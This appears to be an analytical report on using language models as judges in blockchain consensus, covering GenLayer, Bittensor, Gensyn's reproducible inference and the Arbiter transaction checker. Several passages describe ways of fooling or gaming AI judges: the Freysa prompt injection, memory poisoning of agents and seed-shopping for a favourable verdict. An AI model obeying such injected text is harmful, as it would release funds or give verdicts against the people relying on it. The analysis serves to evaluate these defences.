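| Changing the model, its settings or its prompt | Attacks tuned to one configuration | A common standard for judging the case |

Paraphrasing would be particularly harmful in the translation dispute. A model asked to rewrite a bad translation may well improve it, and the validator would then be judging the rewritten version. If each paraphrased the text differently, the five validators would be judging different versions, and the publisher would learn less from any agreement between them about the text it had paid for.

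Image filters have a similar problem when a panel judges whether a photograph on Collective Memory is authentic. Adding noise and compressing the image might defeat a pixel-level attack, but could also remove evidence of editing.

Changing the prompt can also affect the verdict. The *Semantic Consensus* essay suggests asking one validator to think like a sceptical lawyer, another like an investigative journalist and a third like a financial auditor. These validators might notice different attacks, but they might also honestly disagree about what makes a translation "fit to print".

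GenLayer's software includes ready-made filters for invisible characters, spaces, letter styles and images. These help against crude tricks, but an operator who relies on them alone is using the kind of shared preset that the documentation warns about. The filters also would not have removed the main idea of Freysa's winning message, a false explanation of the approval tool, because it didn't depend on hidden characters.

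The fees also don't encourage operators to invest in better filters. If one validator's filter catches an attack that fools the other four, that validator votes in the minority and loses part of its fee. The operator recovers the loss only if an appeal succeeds and the network then treats the validator's vote as part of the majority. An unusual filter that often changes honest verdicts is even less profitable.

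Cost may also push operators towards weaker models. GenLayer's *Announcing Testnet Bradbury*, from January 2026, suggests that a validator handling thousands of similar cases could train a smaller, cheaper model on its past inputs and outputs. Small models were easier to fool in Maloyan and Namiot's tests. Claimants would also have written some of the training material, giving them a chance to influence later verdicts. Chu cites a related attack on AI agents, in which ordinary queries planted malicious entries in the agents' memory with 98.2 per cent success. That rate wouldn't carry over directly to training, but in both cases an outsider's text can affect decisions long after the original case.

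### The missing test

The same announcement acknowledges that majority voting among several models is not enough, because universal prompt injections have broken all language models in the past and may do so again. It claims that filters make such attacks "exponentially more difficult", but gives no success rates with and without them.

GenLayer planned to use the Bradbury test network to measure how changes to models and filters affect performance. It also proposed inviting the public to break a contract called Wizard of Coin. Its published descriptions of greyboxing contain no results from either. The measurements would also need to cover honest cases, because a filter that blocks every attack by destroying the evidence would be useless.

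Testing greyboxing against old attacks wouldn't be enough. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. When Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, they succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them. The study did not test greyboxing, and random variation between validators might make attacks harder to adapt. But a convincing test would have to give attackers time to study the filters and a reward for beating them, as a live ledger would.

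GenLayer's *Prompt Injection*, updated in June 2026, more modestly advises contract authors to accept as little free text as possible, restrict the model's possible outputs, keep the contract's logic simple and consider human review for critical decisions. Limiting free text works for a flight-delay contract that needs only a flight number and a date, but not for a dispute about a translation, where the panel has to judge the text itself. Restricting outputs also has limited value when one of the permitted answers releases the money, as with Freysa, which had only two tools, of which the player needed just one.

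A fixed check outside the model could have stopped that particular trick ("Arbiter: combining fixed rules with a language model"). The winning message offered a $100 deposit. Ordinary software could have checked whether the $100 had arrived and refused to let a deposit trigger an outgoing payment.

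## Bittensor: paying validators for agreement

Like GenLayer, Bittensor pays validators for agreeing with the majority, and it has done so since at least 2023. A protocol can reward agreement when nobody can prove the right answer, but a validator may then earn as much by predicting the other votes, copying them or running a cheaper model as by judging the case. Bittensor's developers have estimated how much validators can earn by copying votes.

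Bittensor is a marketplace for AI services. According to *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (2026), it consists of subnets, each devoted to one task, such as generating text or predicting how proteins fold. Miners do the task, and validators score their work. The network creates new coins, called TAO, and gives 41 per cent of each subnet's share to the miners, 41 per cent to the validators and 18 per cent to the subnet's owner. In March 2026 there were 128 subnets, and TAO had a market value of about $3.4 billion. xTAO (2026), a company that runs a validator, reports that an upgrade in May made room for 256 subnets.

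A small set of approved nodes run by the Rao Foundation, not these validators, decides which transactions are valid, according to Blockworks' *Bittensor Token Transparency Filing*. A wrong score from a validator therefore sends new coins to the wrong miner but doesn't let anyone spend coins they don't have.

Each subnet's owner chooses the scoring method, and there doesn't appear to be a public list of subnets that score with language models. Bittensor is therefore evidence of how validators respond to being paid for agreement, not of how well models judge. The designers of one small test subnet rejected model judges because, according to *Output Quality Scoring (No LLM Judge in v1)*, their non-deterministic scores would make consensus between validators impossible. Bittensor can in fact combine scores that differ, though a validator whose scores differ from the others' loses money. Instead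 of using a model judge, the subnet measures how far an answer's wording overlaps with a reference answer, which penalises a good paraphrase.

### How scores become payments

Suppose each validator divides 100 points among a subnet's miners. For each miner, the network finds the highest score that validators with at least half the stake have matched or exceeded. It lowers any higher score to this benchmark, then pays miners according to the remaining points, weighted by stake. A validator builds up a claim on the miners it scores well, and Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus* explains that the validator's pay depends on these claims and on how much those miners earn.

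In a hypothetical subnet, two miners, X and Y, translate documents. Validators with 90 per cent of the stake give X 70 points and Y 30. A validator with the other 10 per cent notices that X leaves out difficult paragraphs, and gives X 30 and Y 70. The network cuts this validator's score for Y to the majority's 30, so only 60 of its 100 points count. Under the settings Bittensor used in 2024, a validator's long-run pay per staked coin is proportional to the points that count. Although the dissenter is right about X, it therefore earns 40 per cent less per coin than the others.

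Small differences from the benchmark also cost a validator money. If the benchmark for two equally good miners is 50 points each, a validator that gives them 55 and 45 keeps only 95 of its 100 points. A language model whose scores vary slightly between runs would often lose a little this way, while a validator that submits the benchmark loses nothing.

The cuts stop a minority of validators from overpaying a friend's miner. They give no protection against a majority of the stake, which sets the benchmark. Lui and Sun (2025), in *Bittensor Protocol*, examined 6.66 million daily records from 64 subnets, covering March 2023 to February 2025. In the typical subnet, the richest 1 per cent of wallets held 90 per cent of the stake. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1 per cent of wallets together held a majority. (Bittensor changed how it values subnets the day after the data end, so the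 concentration may be different now.)

Lui and Sun also found that validators' rewards followed their stake much more closely than their performance, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.95 for stake and about 0.50 for performance. The link with stake is expected, since the formula pays validators according to their stake. The performance score measures only how closely a validator's scores match the others', so a validator that copied them perfectly would rate very well. Lui and Sun propose tying more of the pay to this score to discourage copying, but that would probably make copying more profitable.

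### Weight copying

Bittensor calls the scores "weights", and they are public. In weight copying, a validator bases its scores on other validators' published ones instead of evaluating the miners. Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem* reports that many large copiers submitted the stake-weighted median score for each miner. This median predicted the benchmark better than any one validator's honest judgement could, so the copiers earned more per coin than the validators who evaluated the miners.

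New validators have another reason to copy. Taostats' *Weight Copying* points out that some miners ignore requests from validators with little stake. A validator needs good results to attract stake from other coin holders, and copying lets a newcomer get those results before evaluating anything.

Punishing copiers directly is difficult because honest validators can look like them. Opentensor's *Weight Copying in Bittensor* (2024), a working paper from the foundation that then led the network's development, defines a copy as a series of scores that stays close to another validator's earlier scores. An honest validator with a slow connection could fit that definition. If a miner's quality rises and falls repeatedly, two validators can each appear to be copying the other.

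Opentensor tried instead to make copying less profitable by temporarily hiding the scores, a method called commit and reveal. Each validator first sends a cryptographic fingerprint of its scores, which commits the validator to those scores without disclosing them. After a deadline, the validator reveals the scores and the network checks them against the fingerprint. The fingerprint also covers a random number. Without it, identical scores would always produce the same fingerprint, and a copier could recognise them. The scores should be out of date by the time a copier can read them.

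To estimate the effect, Opentensor took about two days of real scores from 30 subnets in May 2024 and added a simulated validator that held 5 per cent of the stake and always copied the latest result it could see. On 20 subnets, hiding the scores for between 1.2 and 22.8 hours was enough to push the copier's earnings per coin below those of the median validator. On the other 10, no delay Opentensor tested was long enough.

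Copying can be worthwhile even when it earns less than the median validator's income. A coin holder who doesn't want to evaluate miners can instead delegate the coins to a validator, which by default keeps 18 per cent of the income. Copying therefore beats delegating if it earns more than 82 per cent of the median, as it did on all 30 subnets. On five of them, a long delay left the copier with 95 per cent of the median, so honest work paid better only if it cost less than 5 per cent of that income. Opentensor had already seen validators copying, so the median validator may also have been a copier. If so, copying compares even better with honest work than these figures indicate.

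The foundation deployed commit and reveal on the live network in December 2024, as TAO Times' *Cheaters Begone!* reported. A loophole in early versions let a validator wait for the others to reveal their scores before deciding whether to reveal its own. The current version, described in Bittensor's *Commit Reveal* (updated in August 2026), encrypts the scores and unlocks them automatically at a set time. The feature is off unless a subnet's owner turns it on.

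Hiding scores works only if they change, because old scores are nearly as good as new ones when the ranking of miners stays much the same from day to day. A longer delay also makes new miners wait longer for their scores to count, and the network may remove them before then unless the owner extends their grace period.

Opentensor's *Amplifying the Weight-copying Penalty in Bittensor* (2024) tested an additional measure, "liquid alpha", which changes how quickly validators' claims on miners adjust. In a simulation where one miner's quality changed sharply, liquid alpha cut the copier's income by about a quarter at one point. When the quality change was small, liquid alpha cut that income by 6 per cent at first but later helped the copier.

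GenLayer's panels are less exposed to this kind of copying because each dispute is new and the votes are secret. But a validator can still predict the others' votes by running the model that most of them use.

### The verifier's dilemma

Validators also have a reason not to check when fraud is rare, a problem known as the verifier's dilemma. Checking costs money and finds nothing if nobody cheats, so validators stop doing it, and cheating then becomes profitable.

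Liu and Zeng (2024), in *Games in Public Announcement*, analysed it for optimistic rollups, which process transactions away from the main blockchain and post only the results. A result stands unless somebody challenges it in time. In their model, a proposer posts a result and a validator decides whether to check it. They prove that there is no equilibrium in which both always do the same thing. If checking is cheap enough, the equilibrium is for each to act at random, at these rates:

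chance of cheating = C / (δS − T)

chance of checking = (Z − B) / (Z + S)

Here C is the cost of a check, S is the proposer's deposit, and δ is the share of that deposit that goes to a validator who exposes a fraud. An accepted result earns the validator T and the proposer B. The proposer gains Z from a false result that nobody catches.

Suppose the deposit is 1,000 coins and a successful challenger gets half. An accepted result pays 100 coins to each side, whether or not the validator checked it. A check costs 4 coins and a successful fraud is worth 9,000. The proposer then cheats 1 per cent of the time, because 4 / (500 − 100) = 0.01. At that rate, a check earns the validator an extra 400 coins one time in a hundred, which just covers its cost. The validator checks 89 per cent of the time, so about 11 in every 10,000 results are false and get through.

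If a check costs 40 coins, the proposer cheats 10 per cent of the time. Adding a second validator doesn't make it more likely that somebody checks. In the equilibrium where both behave alike, each checks about 67 per cent of the time, and the chance that neither does is still 11 per cent. In another equilibrium, only one of them ever checks.

The model assumes that a check always finds fraud and that the validator can prove it. This is reasonable for a rollup, where the main blockchain can settle a challenge by computation. A language model can only report that a translation seems bad, and the challenger must then convince other language models. In the example, cheating is unprofitable only if the proposer is caught more than 89 per cent of the time. If challenges to bad translations succeed only half the time, cheating is profitable even when the validator checks every translation.

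### When the better judge earns less

Language models also make it harder to tell which validators have done the work. A yes vote looks the same whether the validator read the whole case or none of it, and a model can write plausible reasons either way.

The table gives an invented example in which validators approve or reject claims and earn 10 cents for each vote that matches the majority. Four claims in five are valid. Most validators run one popular model, which is right 90 per cent of the time, and the other models make unrelated mistakes.

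| What a validator does | Right | Matches the majority | Cost per case | Net income per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the popular model | 90% | 100% | 2 cents | 8.0 cents |
| Runs a better model | 95% | 86% | 2 cents | 6.6 cents |
| Runs a small imitation of the popular model | 88% | 97% | 0.2 cents | 9.5 cents |
| Approves everything unread | 80% | 74% | nothing | 7.4 cents |

The most accurate validator earns the least. It disagrees with the majority in 14 per cent of cases and is right in about two-thirds of those, but the protocol counts every disagreement as an error. Confiscating part of its stake for each disagreement would widen the gap between its earnings and those of the other validators.

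Bittensor's developers tried to reduce this penalty in the third version of its consensus rules. According to Bittensor's account of that version, earlier ones gave too little to validators who recognised good miners early. In the second version, a validator couldn't build up a claim on a miner until others with enough stake were scoring it too. The third version lets the claim grow sooner. This helps a validator that is right before the others, but not one that is right when the others never come to agree with it.

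### Possible remedies

Secret votes stop copying, but they wouldn't change anything in the table, because none of the four validators needs to see another's vote.

Planted test cases with known answers are more promising because they reward accuracy. Opentensor suggests inserting tests at random and setting a larger penalty for failure when tests are rarer. If one case in 50 is a test and skipping the work saves 2 cents a case, the penalty has to be more than $1 to outweigh the saving. It has to be about $20 to make the 95 per cent model the best paid of the four, assuming the models do as well on tests as on real cases. An honest validator with that model would fail about one test in every 1,000 cases, losing $20 out of $66.

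The tests also have to look like real cases. *VeriLLM* (2025), a design for checking the output of language models, sends tests and ordinary work in the same format so that a lazy validator can't do only the tests properly. It also makes each validator commit to its computation before learning which parts it must reveal. Inference Labs' *Proof of weights* proposes a cryptographic proof that a Bittensor validator calculated its scores. Such methods can show that a validator did the work (see "Gensyn: making a model's verdict reproducible").

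For a translation contract, a designer could delete a paragraph from a good translation. This would catch validators that don't read the text, but wouldn't show which ones can judge style.

*Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups* (Landis, 2023) identifies two problems with using deliberate mistakes in rollups. Somebody has to pay for the deposits lost on them, and validators may learn which proposers make the mistakes and check only those. The paper also suggests hiding rewards, or "Easter eggs", that a validator can find only by checking properly. This would be difficult with documents, because a validator might find the reward with a simple text search, without judging the case.

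Peer prediction, which Opentensor proposes for work with no known right answer, changes the payment formula. One version pays two validators for agreeing on the same case and subtracts a payment if their answers to different cases also match. A validator that approves everything earns nothing on average, because it agrees with the others no more often on the same case than on different ones. But the popular model in the table would still earn more than the better one, with 38 points of extra agreement against 23, because the formula rewards shared mistakes as much as shared knowledge. *It Takes Two* (2024) adds that a common type of peer prediction becomes unreliable when cheating is very rare, because the payments depend on probabilities too small to estimate.

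A protocol can also pay dissenters later if they appeal and win. An outsider who appeals on GenLayer must win more than two-thirds of their appeals to profit. The better model in the table is right in 68 per cent of its disagreements with the majority, so an outsider relying on it would barely profit even if every appeal reached the right answer. Reaching the right answer every time would require a judge that doesn't share the majority's mistakes, such as the human jury that Buterin proposed.

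## Gensyn: making a model's verdict reproducible

Bittensor pays validators for agreement because nobody can check an opinion by recomputing it. But if a model gave exactly the same answer on every machine, a network could check its verdict by repeating the calculation, as it does with a payment. A vote that didn't match would again be a sign that something had gone wrong. Gensyn, a company that builds infrastructure for AI, has written software to make models' answers reproducible in this way. People who create bets on Delphi, Gensyn's prediction market, can use the software to decide who gets paid.

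### Why one model gives different answers

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities and usually draws a token at random. If "approve" has a probability of 70 per cent and "reject" 30 per cent, two honest validators will draw different words 42 per cent of the time. Validators can easily remove this kind of variation by always taking the highest-scoring token, or by using the same seed, a starting number that determines the pseudo-random numbers used in the draw.

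The other differences come from rounding. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, −100 and 0.4. If it adds 100 and 0.4 first, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding −100 leaves 0. If it adds 100 and −100 first, the total is 0.4. If this total is the score for "approve" and "reject" scores 0.2, the model rejects the claim with the first order and approves it with the second.

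Real chips usually keep about seven digits while adding, though they often store the result with only two or three. The rounding errors are small, so they change a word only when two tokens nearly tie. But each token affects the ones after it, so one different word early on can change the reasoning and the verdict.

The order of addition varies because graphics processors (GPUs) split long sums among thousands of small units, and the partial results may not combine in the same order each time. Servers also process requests from several users in one batch. The software may divide the sums differently for a batch of 4 than for a batch of 40, so an answer can depend on how busy the server was. PyTorch, a standard library for running models, has a deterministic mode that gives repeatable results on one type of chip, but Gensyn notes that the A100 and the H100, two generations of Nvidia GPU, will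 still produce different outputs.

### The receipt

Gensyn's Reproducible Execution Environment (REE) replaces the usual arithmetic routines with its own, called RepOps. On every chip, these add the numbers in each sum in the same order and round the results of functions such as exponentials in the same way. *Verde* (2025), a paper by researchers at Gensyn, New York University and the investor a16z crypto, describes RepOps and a procedure for settling disputes. A poster on bitwise-reproducible operators from Gensyn and New York University won the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy's *Best Poster Award* (2026), which shows interest from other researchers but is not an independent test.

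Gensyn calls the reproducible mode "slightly slower" than the others. The mode works on models of up to 72 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a model that size take up 144 gigabytes, so checking its verdict requires more than one high-end GPU.

Each run produces a receipt, which records the exact model version, prompt, settings and answer, along with hashes, short fingerprints that change if the data change. Validating a receipt means recomputing the hashes, which takes almost no computation. Verifying it means running the model again and comparing the output.

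A forged receipt can pass validation, although *Introducing REE* (Ortega, Decker and Boneville) states that validation shows nobody has tampered with the receipt. Computing the hashes requires no secret, so a forger can change the answer and compute new hashes to match. The forger might not even need new hashes. Gensyn's list of what the main hash covers includes the output tokens but not the readable text, so someone could change "No" to "Yes" in the text and leave every hash intact. According to another line in the documentation, however, the hash covers all fields. Either way, only running the model again reliably exposes a forgery.

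A second run has to use the same version of REE. Version 0.8.0 changed some results on Nvidia GPUs for contexts longer than 256 tokens, a length that most real disputes probably exceed, and the two releases before it also changed some outputs. A challenger with the latest version could therefore get a different answer from the one in an honest receipt. Gensyn advises checking an old receipt with the version that produced it. A network that confiscated deposits over a mismatch would have to require this, and would need the old version to stay available for as long as anyone could bring a challenge. Parts of REE are proprietary and come from Gensyn's servers, so the old version's availability would depend on Gensyn.

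### Settling a bet on Delphi

Delphi opened to the public in April 2026. Anyone can create a market, and the creator chooses the model that will judge it. Gensyn's chief executive, Ben Fielding, said in The Block's *a16z crypto-backed Gensyn launches Delphi, an AI-settled information markets platform* that the model's weights are fixed at that point.

Delphi therefore lets creators choose between two kinds of judge. The documentation for its test network lists cloud models such as GPT-5.3, Gemini 3 and Claude 4.6, which can search the internet but which nobody can rerun exactly. Creators can instead use an open model inside REE, which anyone can rerun, but without internet access. The largest models that Gensyn lists as tested with REE, Qwen2.5-72B and two 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama, date from 2024, so a creator who wants a verdict that others can check has to accept an older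 and weaker model.

Gensyn's *Create a Market* gives the example of a market on whether it rained in Los Angeles on 8 April 2026. The creator has 24 hours after betting closes to settle the market, according to Gensyn's *Settling a Market*. If the market uses a model in REE, the creator looks up the rainfall on a weather site, finds 0.02 inches, and adds that figure to the prompt. The creator then runs the model, pastes the receipt into Delphi and selects the winning outcome by hand. Anyone can run the model again and confirm that it gives the same answer from the same figure.

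The second run can't confirm that the market's creator entered the right figure. Gensyn's *How AI Settlement Works* gives the example of a market on whether oil will pass $120 a barrel. If the true price is $107 and the creator enters $127, the model answers yes and the receipt passes every check. The instructions for the test network describe no way to dispute a settlement, so a trader could look up the price, show that the creator got it wrong, and still lose the bet.

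Creators can also bet on the markets they settle. They earn 1.5 per cent of the volume traded, or $300 on a market of $20,000, so someone with $5,000 at risk could gain far more from a false figure than from the fee. A creator could also limit a loss by missing the deadline. If the creator does nothing for 24 hours, Delphi refunds all the traders, and the creator loses only the money that opened the market. Suppose a creator put up $100 to open a market and then, from another account, bet $1,000 on what turned out to be the losing side. Missing the deadline would cost the creator $100 and the fee, rather than the $1,000 lost by settling honestly.

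Announcing the launch, Gensyn (2026) claimed that settlement by verifiable AI models removes "the risk of human manipulation or bias". Under the test network's rules, it removes that risk from only one step, the reasoning from the figure to the answer, and only if the creator has chosen REE.

The design for the main network depends less on the creator. Gensyn's *Building Delphi* describes an option, so far available for partner markets, in which a specialist provider runs REE on the creator's behalf. A disclosure filing published by Blockworks describes an oracle that runs automatically, with the model, prompt, data sources and timing all fixed in advance. This would prevent a creator from inventing an oil price, but the oracle could still use a wrong price published by a website.

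The filing also says that deposits and slashing for the oracles will arrive in stages. In December 2025, Gensyn (2025) was already planning to settle machine-learning competitions on Delphi by refereed delegation, the method in *Verde*. Two or more providers do the same job. If their answers differ, they compare intermediate results, halving the range each time, until they find the first step where they disagree. A calculation of 1,024 steps takes ten halvings. A referee then repeats only that step and rules for whoever got it right, so one honest provider is enough, however many others are dishonest. This works only if honest providers' results match to the last digit, because otherwise the first disagreement might be a harmless rounding error.

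Gensyn's accounts of Delphi mention no disputed settlement, which isn't surprising if the rules provide no way to dispute one. *Building Delphi* does report that, on the test network, the easiest way to get a wrong settlement was with a vague prompt. The rain question could be an example of a vague prompt, because one part of Los Angeles may record 0.02 inches on a day when another stays dry.

### Choosing among repeatable answers

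A dishonest creator with accurate data could still rerun the model in search of a favourable verdict. REE draws tokens at random by default, starting from a set seed, and Gensyn's programming tools let the person running the model change that seed. The Blockworks filing doesn't list the seed among the things the contract fixes in advance. If one seed in ten produces a "yes" in a close case, a creator who tries 20 seeds has an 88 per cent chance of getting at least one "yes". The receipt for that run would still be genuine.

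REE also has a setting that inserts a chosen token at a chosen point in the answer. Gensyn provides it to cut short a model's reasoning, but the documentation doesn't restrict it to that use, so a creator could apparently insert the word "Yes" where the verdict belongs. Anyone who repeated the run with the same settings would get the same output. A checker therefore has to read the settings as well as compare the answers.

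A contract could close most of these gaps by fixing every setting in advance and taking the seed from a random number that the ledger publishes after the evidence is locked. A creator who knew the seed before then could reword the evidence until the model gave the desired answer.

### Other ways to show which model ran

Running the model again is one of several ways to check an operator's claim about its model. As with optimistic rollups, this usually happens only when someone challenges a result. It adds almost no computation when nobody objects, but at least one honest party must have the hardware and a reason to use it, so the verifier's dilemma fully applies.

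A zero-knowledge proof removes the need for a watchful challenger. The operator turns the model's calculation into a very large set of equations and produces a short proof that its answer satisfies them. Others can check the proof quickly without running the model or seeing its weights, relying on the mathematics and the software that applies it. The difficulty, as Xia and colleagues' example showed, is the amount of computing needed to produce the proof. In *Trust, but Verify*, Yuan, Campoy and colleagues (2025) put it at about 100 times the amount needed to run a model with 13 billion parameters.

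Two of their other objections to these proofs are weaker. They cite research in which a one-million-parameter model needed more than 25 gigabytes of memory, and conclude that useful models are out of reach. At that rate, the 13-billion-parameter model would have needed about 325,000 gigabytes, far more than any GPU has, so the figures must come from very different proof systems. They also claim that an operator could fake the proof if the model is open source, but a sound proof doesn't depend on keeping the model secret, so knowing the weights wouldn't help an operator forge one.

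Another approach uses trusted hardware, chips with a protected area that runs a program out of the operator's reach and signs a statement of exactly which program it ran. Users have to trust the manufacturer and the chip's physical security. Yuan and colleagues write that an operator can't fake such a statement, but researchers have extracted secret keys from chips of this kind, especially when they had physical access to the machine, which an operator always has. Yuan and colleagues cite a slowdown of up to a factor of two, but that figure is for ordinary processors, not the GPUs that run most large models. They also point out that a server could run the right model in the protected area and answer customers with another. A designer can address this by having the protected program sign each answer.

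The method that takes the least computation is to question the operators and compare their answers. Yuan and colleagues designed it for Gaia, a network where people offer language models from their own computers. Approved validators repeatedly send each node test questions. An encoder, like the one Xu and colleagues used, turns each answer into a point, and the validators flag nodes whose points lie far from the rest. Every 12 hours the network combines the reports. It may suspend rewards to an outlier node and confiscate the deposit of one judged malicious.

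To test the idea, they asked three models 20 factual questions, 25 times each. They report that the distance between different models' average answers was 32 to 65 times the spread of each model's own answers. The comparison is flawed because their formulas add up differences across all 1,536 dimensions for the distance, but average over dimensions for the spread. Multiplying the spread by the square root of 1,536, about 39, puts both on the same scale. The widest spread is then 0.24, which is within the range of average distances between models, 0.16 to 0.31.

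One answer is therefore not enough to identify a model, but the average of 25 may well be, since two such averages from the same model would typically differ by only about 0.07 by chance. However, each model ran on a single node, so the experiment doesn't show whether two honest nodes with different hardware would produce similar averages. The method also tests a node's general behaviour rather than a particular verdict. A node that recognised the test questions could answer them with the right model and use a cheaper one for paying customers. If most nodes used a cheaper model and failed to hide it from the test, the honest nodes would be the outliers.

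| Method | What it relies on | Extra cost | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the model again with REE | One honest party that checks | One more run per check | 72 billion parameters |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The mathematics and its software | About 100 times the original run | 13 billion |
| Trusted hardware | The chip's maker and physical security | Up to double the time on ordinary processors | Whatever fits in protected memory |
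| Test questions and votes | Mostly honest nodes | Many repeated questions | 27 billion |

REE's limit applies to version 0.8.0. The overhead figures for proofs and trusted hardware come from research published in 2025 or earlier, so both may have fallen since. Only trusted hardware and zero-knowledge proofs can verify a model whose owner keeps the weights private. GenLayer doesn't require identical outputs because its validators can accept different ones that pass an equivalence test, but it can't distinguish honest variation from the use of a cheaper model.

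### HadAgent: a ledger that assumes determinism

*HadAgent* (Jimenez, Weatherspoon and colleagues, 2026) proposes a blockchain that works only if inference is reproducible. Nodes earn the right to create blocks by running language models for customers instead of by Bitcoin-style mining. A master node assigns each job, repeats the calculation and records a score. Several masters then vote on which records enter the next block.

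Checking a model's answer can be much faster than generating it. A model generates a 300-token answer in about 300 passes, one for each token, but a checker who already has the answer can test all 300 positions in one pass. But the two procedures add numbers in different ways, so ordinary software may round their results differently.

HadAgent sorts the nodes that run the models into tiers by their record. A new node's results must pass the full check before the customer sees them. After five correct rounds in a row, the node becomes trusted, and its answers go to customers immediately while the check runs in the background. A trusted node that fails twice in a row drops to the lower tier, and two more failures remove it from the network.

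Jimenez and colleagues assume that every compliant node produces identical output. They require the same software version and numerical precision, but this doesn't guarantee identical output across different GPUs. When outputs differ for this reason, the network penalizes honest nodes for their hardware. If rounding spoiled one result in five, independently each time, a new honest node would have about a 25 per cent chance of removal before it could earn trust. Masters with different chips could also produce different results, which would stall the block.

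The system allows small deviations in the score. The operators could widen that margin to protect honest nodes, but this would also let through a node that had substituted a slightly cheaper model.

Even with perfect determinism, the rule about consecutive failures lets a trusted node cheat in every other round. The node never fails twice in a row, so it keeps its status and continues to send false answers straight to customers. Elsewhere in the paper, a node loses trust after a single verified failure. That rule would fix the problem, but one failure caused by a rounding error could then end a node's trusted status.

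The reported tests don't settle any of this. The prototype rejected all 16 faulty inputs, but these were records and blocks with missing fields, wrong hashes or invalid signatures, which any ordinary blockchain would also reject. All the tests ran on one Mac. Jimenez and colleagues also report that the system removes hostile nodes within two rounds and promotes honest ones within five, but two and five are the thresholds they chose. The paper still has the placeholder "X nodes" where the size of the test network should be. The researchers leave determinism across different GPUs to future work, although that is the problem RepOps addresses.

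HadAgent also requires only more than half of the masters to be honest, not the classical two-thirds. If messages can arrive late, one dishonest master may be able to approve conflicting blocks, as in the earlier example with three validators.

### A public register of checks

ERC-8004, an Ethereum standard for identifying and assessing AI agents, includes a validation registry that can show prospective customers the results of these checks in a common format. The agent's owner files a request that names a validator, links to the agent's work and includes a hash of it. The validator replies with a score from 0 to 100 and can attach evidence. To reach that score, it might run the model again, check a zero-knowledge proof or examine a statement from trusted hardware.

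The registry records the score without evaluating it, and leaves payment and slashing to whoever runs the check. A score of 100 might mean that a second run matched the first exactly, or that another language model rated the answer highly. The owner also chooses the validator and can pick a lenient one. A contract that releases money at a score of 80 should therefore specify which validators and which kind of check it accepts.

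### A correct run and a correct verdict

Reproducible inference would solve part of the problem that language models create for ordinary consensus. If all five validators on a panel ran the same model in REE with the same prompt and settings, the honest ones would always agree, so a dissenting vote would be good evidence of a fault and slashing would make sense again. But the panel would be no more accurate than a single validator.

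A network could instead assign each validator a different model and require a receipt from each. This would give Semantic Quorum Assurance the check it lacks on a public ledger. But the receipts wouldn't prove that each operator had done its own work. The output is the same on any machine, and the main hash doesn't record which machine produced it, so one operator could run a model and pass the result to others.

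None of these methods shows that a verdict is right. As Ortega and colleagues write, "A receipt is not a lie detector." A model that makes an error in reading a contract will make the same error on every supported chip. Gensyn warns that some versions of Qwen 2.5 may produce repetitive text or unexpected words in reproducible mode, and a receipt for such an answer would still verify.

Reproducibility also makes the private rehearsal that Buterin warned about more reliable. With an ordinary open model, a note defending the translation might work on the translator's own machine but fail on the ledger because of a different random draw. With a reproducible model, a translator who knows the full prompt, the settings and the seed will get the same result at home as on the ledger.

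Keeping the seed secret until the evidence is locked would take away that certainty. But the translator could still measure in advance that a note succeeds with, say, 90 per cent of seeds, and decide whether the fee is worth paying.

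## Arbiter: combining fixed rules with a language model

A model that gives the same answer on every machine can still give a wrong one. One way to limit the harm is to leave the model fewer decisions. Arbiter, which checks cryptocurrency transactions before they go through, uses ordinary software for anything a programmer can state exactly, such as an amount or an address, and a language model for the rest. Yao, Jagannath and colleagues, in *Auditable LLM Arbiter for DeFi Security*, presented it in February 2026 at a workshop of the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium. ("DeFi" is decentralised finance, meaning trading and lending through smart contracts.)

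Arbiter doesn't vote on blocks. It approves or refuses a transaction that ordinary validators will later check by recomputation.

### From a request to a transaction

A crypto trader normally signs an exact transaction. In intent-based trading, the trader states a goal and a third party, called a solver, builds the transaction. *OMNIINTENT* (2026) gives the example of a trader who wants to deposit 10 ether, borrow USDC below a certain interest rate, buy another asset and move it to a different blockchain before a deadline. This takes at least four transactions by hand, but only one request to a solver. The trader must first authorise the solver to act on their assets.

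The solver may then do something the user didn't ask for. Xia and colleagues define "solver faithfulness" as the requirement that the result satisfy every constraint in the original request. A blockchain can't enforce constraints that appear only in the request, because it receives only the transaction.

In Yao and colleagues' example, a user wants to exchange 1,500 USDC for at least 0.50 WETH, a tradable form of ether, with at most 0.5 per cent slippage (movement away from the expected price). The solver writes a minimum of 0.48 WETH into the transaction. The exchange's contract enforces that minimum, so it will complete the trade at 0.48 WETH without an error. At the user's limit price of 3,000 USDC per WETH, the missing 0.02 WETH is worth 60 USDC.

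### How Arbiter checks a transaction

Arbiter first extracts the same fields from the request and the transaction, including the operation, tokens, amounts, fees and deadline. It has to convert the amounts because contracts store them as whole numbers. USDC has six decimal places and WETH has 18, so 0.48 WETH appears in the transaction as 480,000,000,000,000,000.

It then runs a graph of checks, in which some checks wait for the results of others. The lending service Compound and the exchanges Uniswap and CoW Protocol each have a separate graph. Compound's graph has 19 checks.

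| Level | Fixed rules | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Operation, format, gas limit, sanctions lists, scam tokens, risky trading settings | Manipulative language in the request |
| 1 | Tokens, amounts, fees, deadline, order of steps, spending permission, contract address | None |
| 2 | Slippage | Overall match with the request |
| 3 | None | Subtle changes to the transaction's settings |
| 4 | None | Remaining requirements, consistency between fields |

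Checks on the same level can run at the same time. Eleven of the 19 are critical, and if any of those fails, Arbiter rejects the transaction and skips the remaining checks. Ten of the critical checks are fixed rules, and in the other, the model searches for manipulative language. Each failed check produces a short written reason, and Arbiter names one of them as the main cause.

All five authors work for Nava, which is building a product around Arbiter. Nava's *Arbiter* describes a slightly different order, in which the software calls the model only after a transaction has passed the fixed rules. According to Nava's *The Arbiter*, the software checks plain token transfers with about eight rules and no model.

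### The 0.48 WETH order

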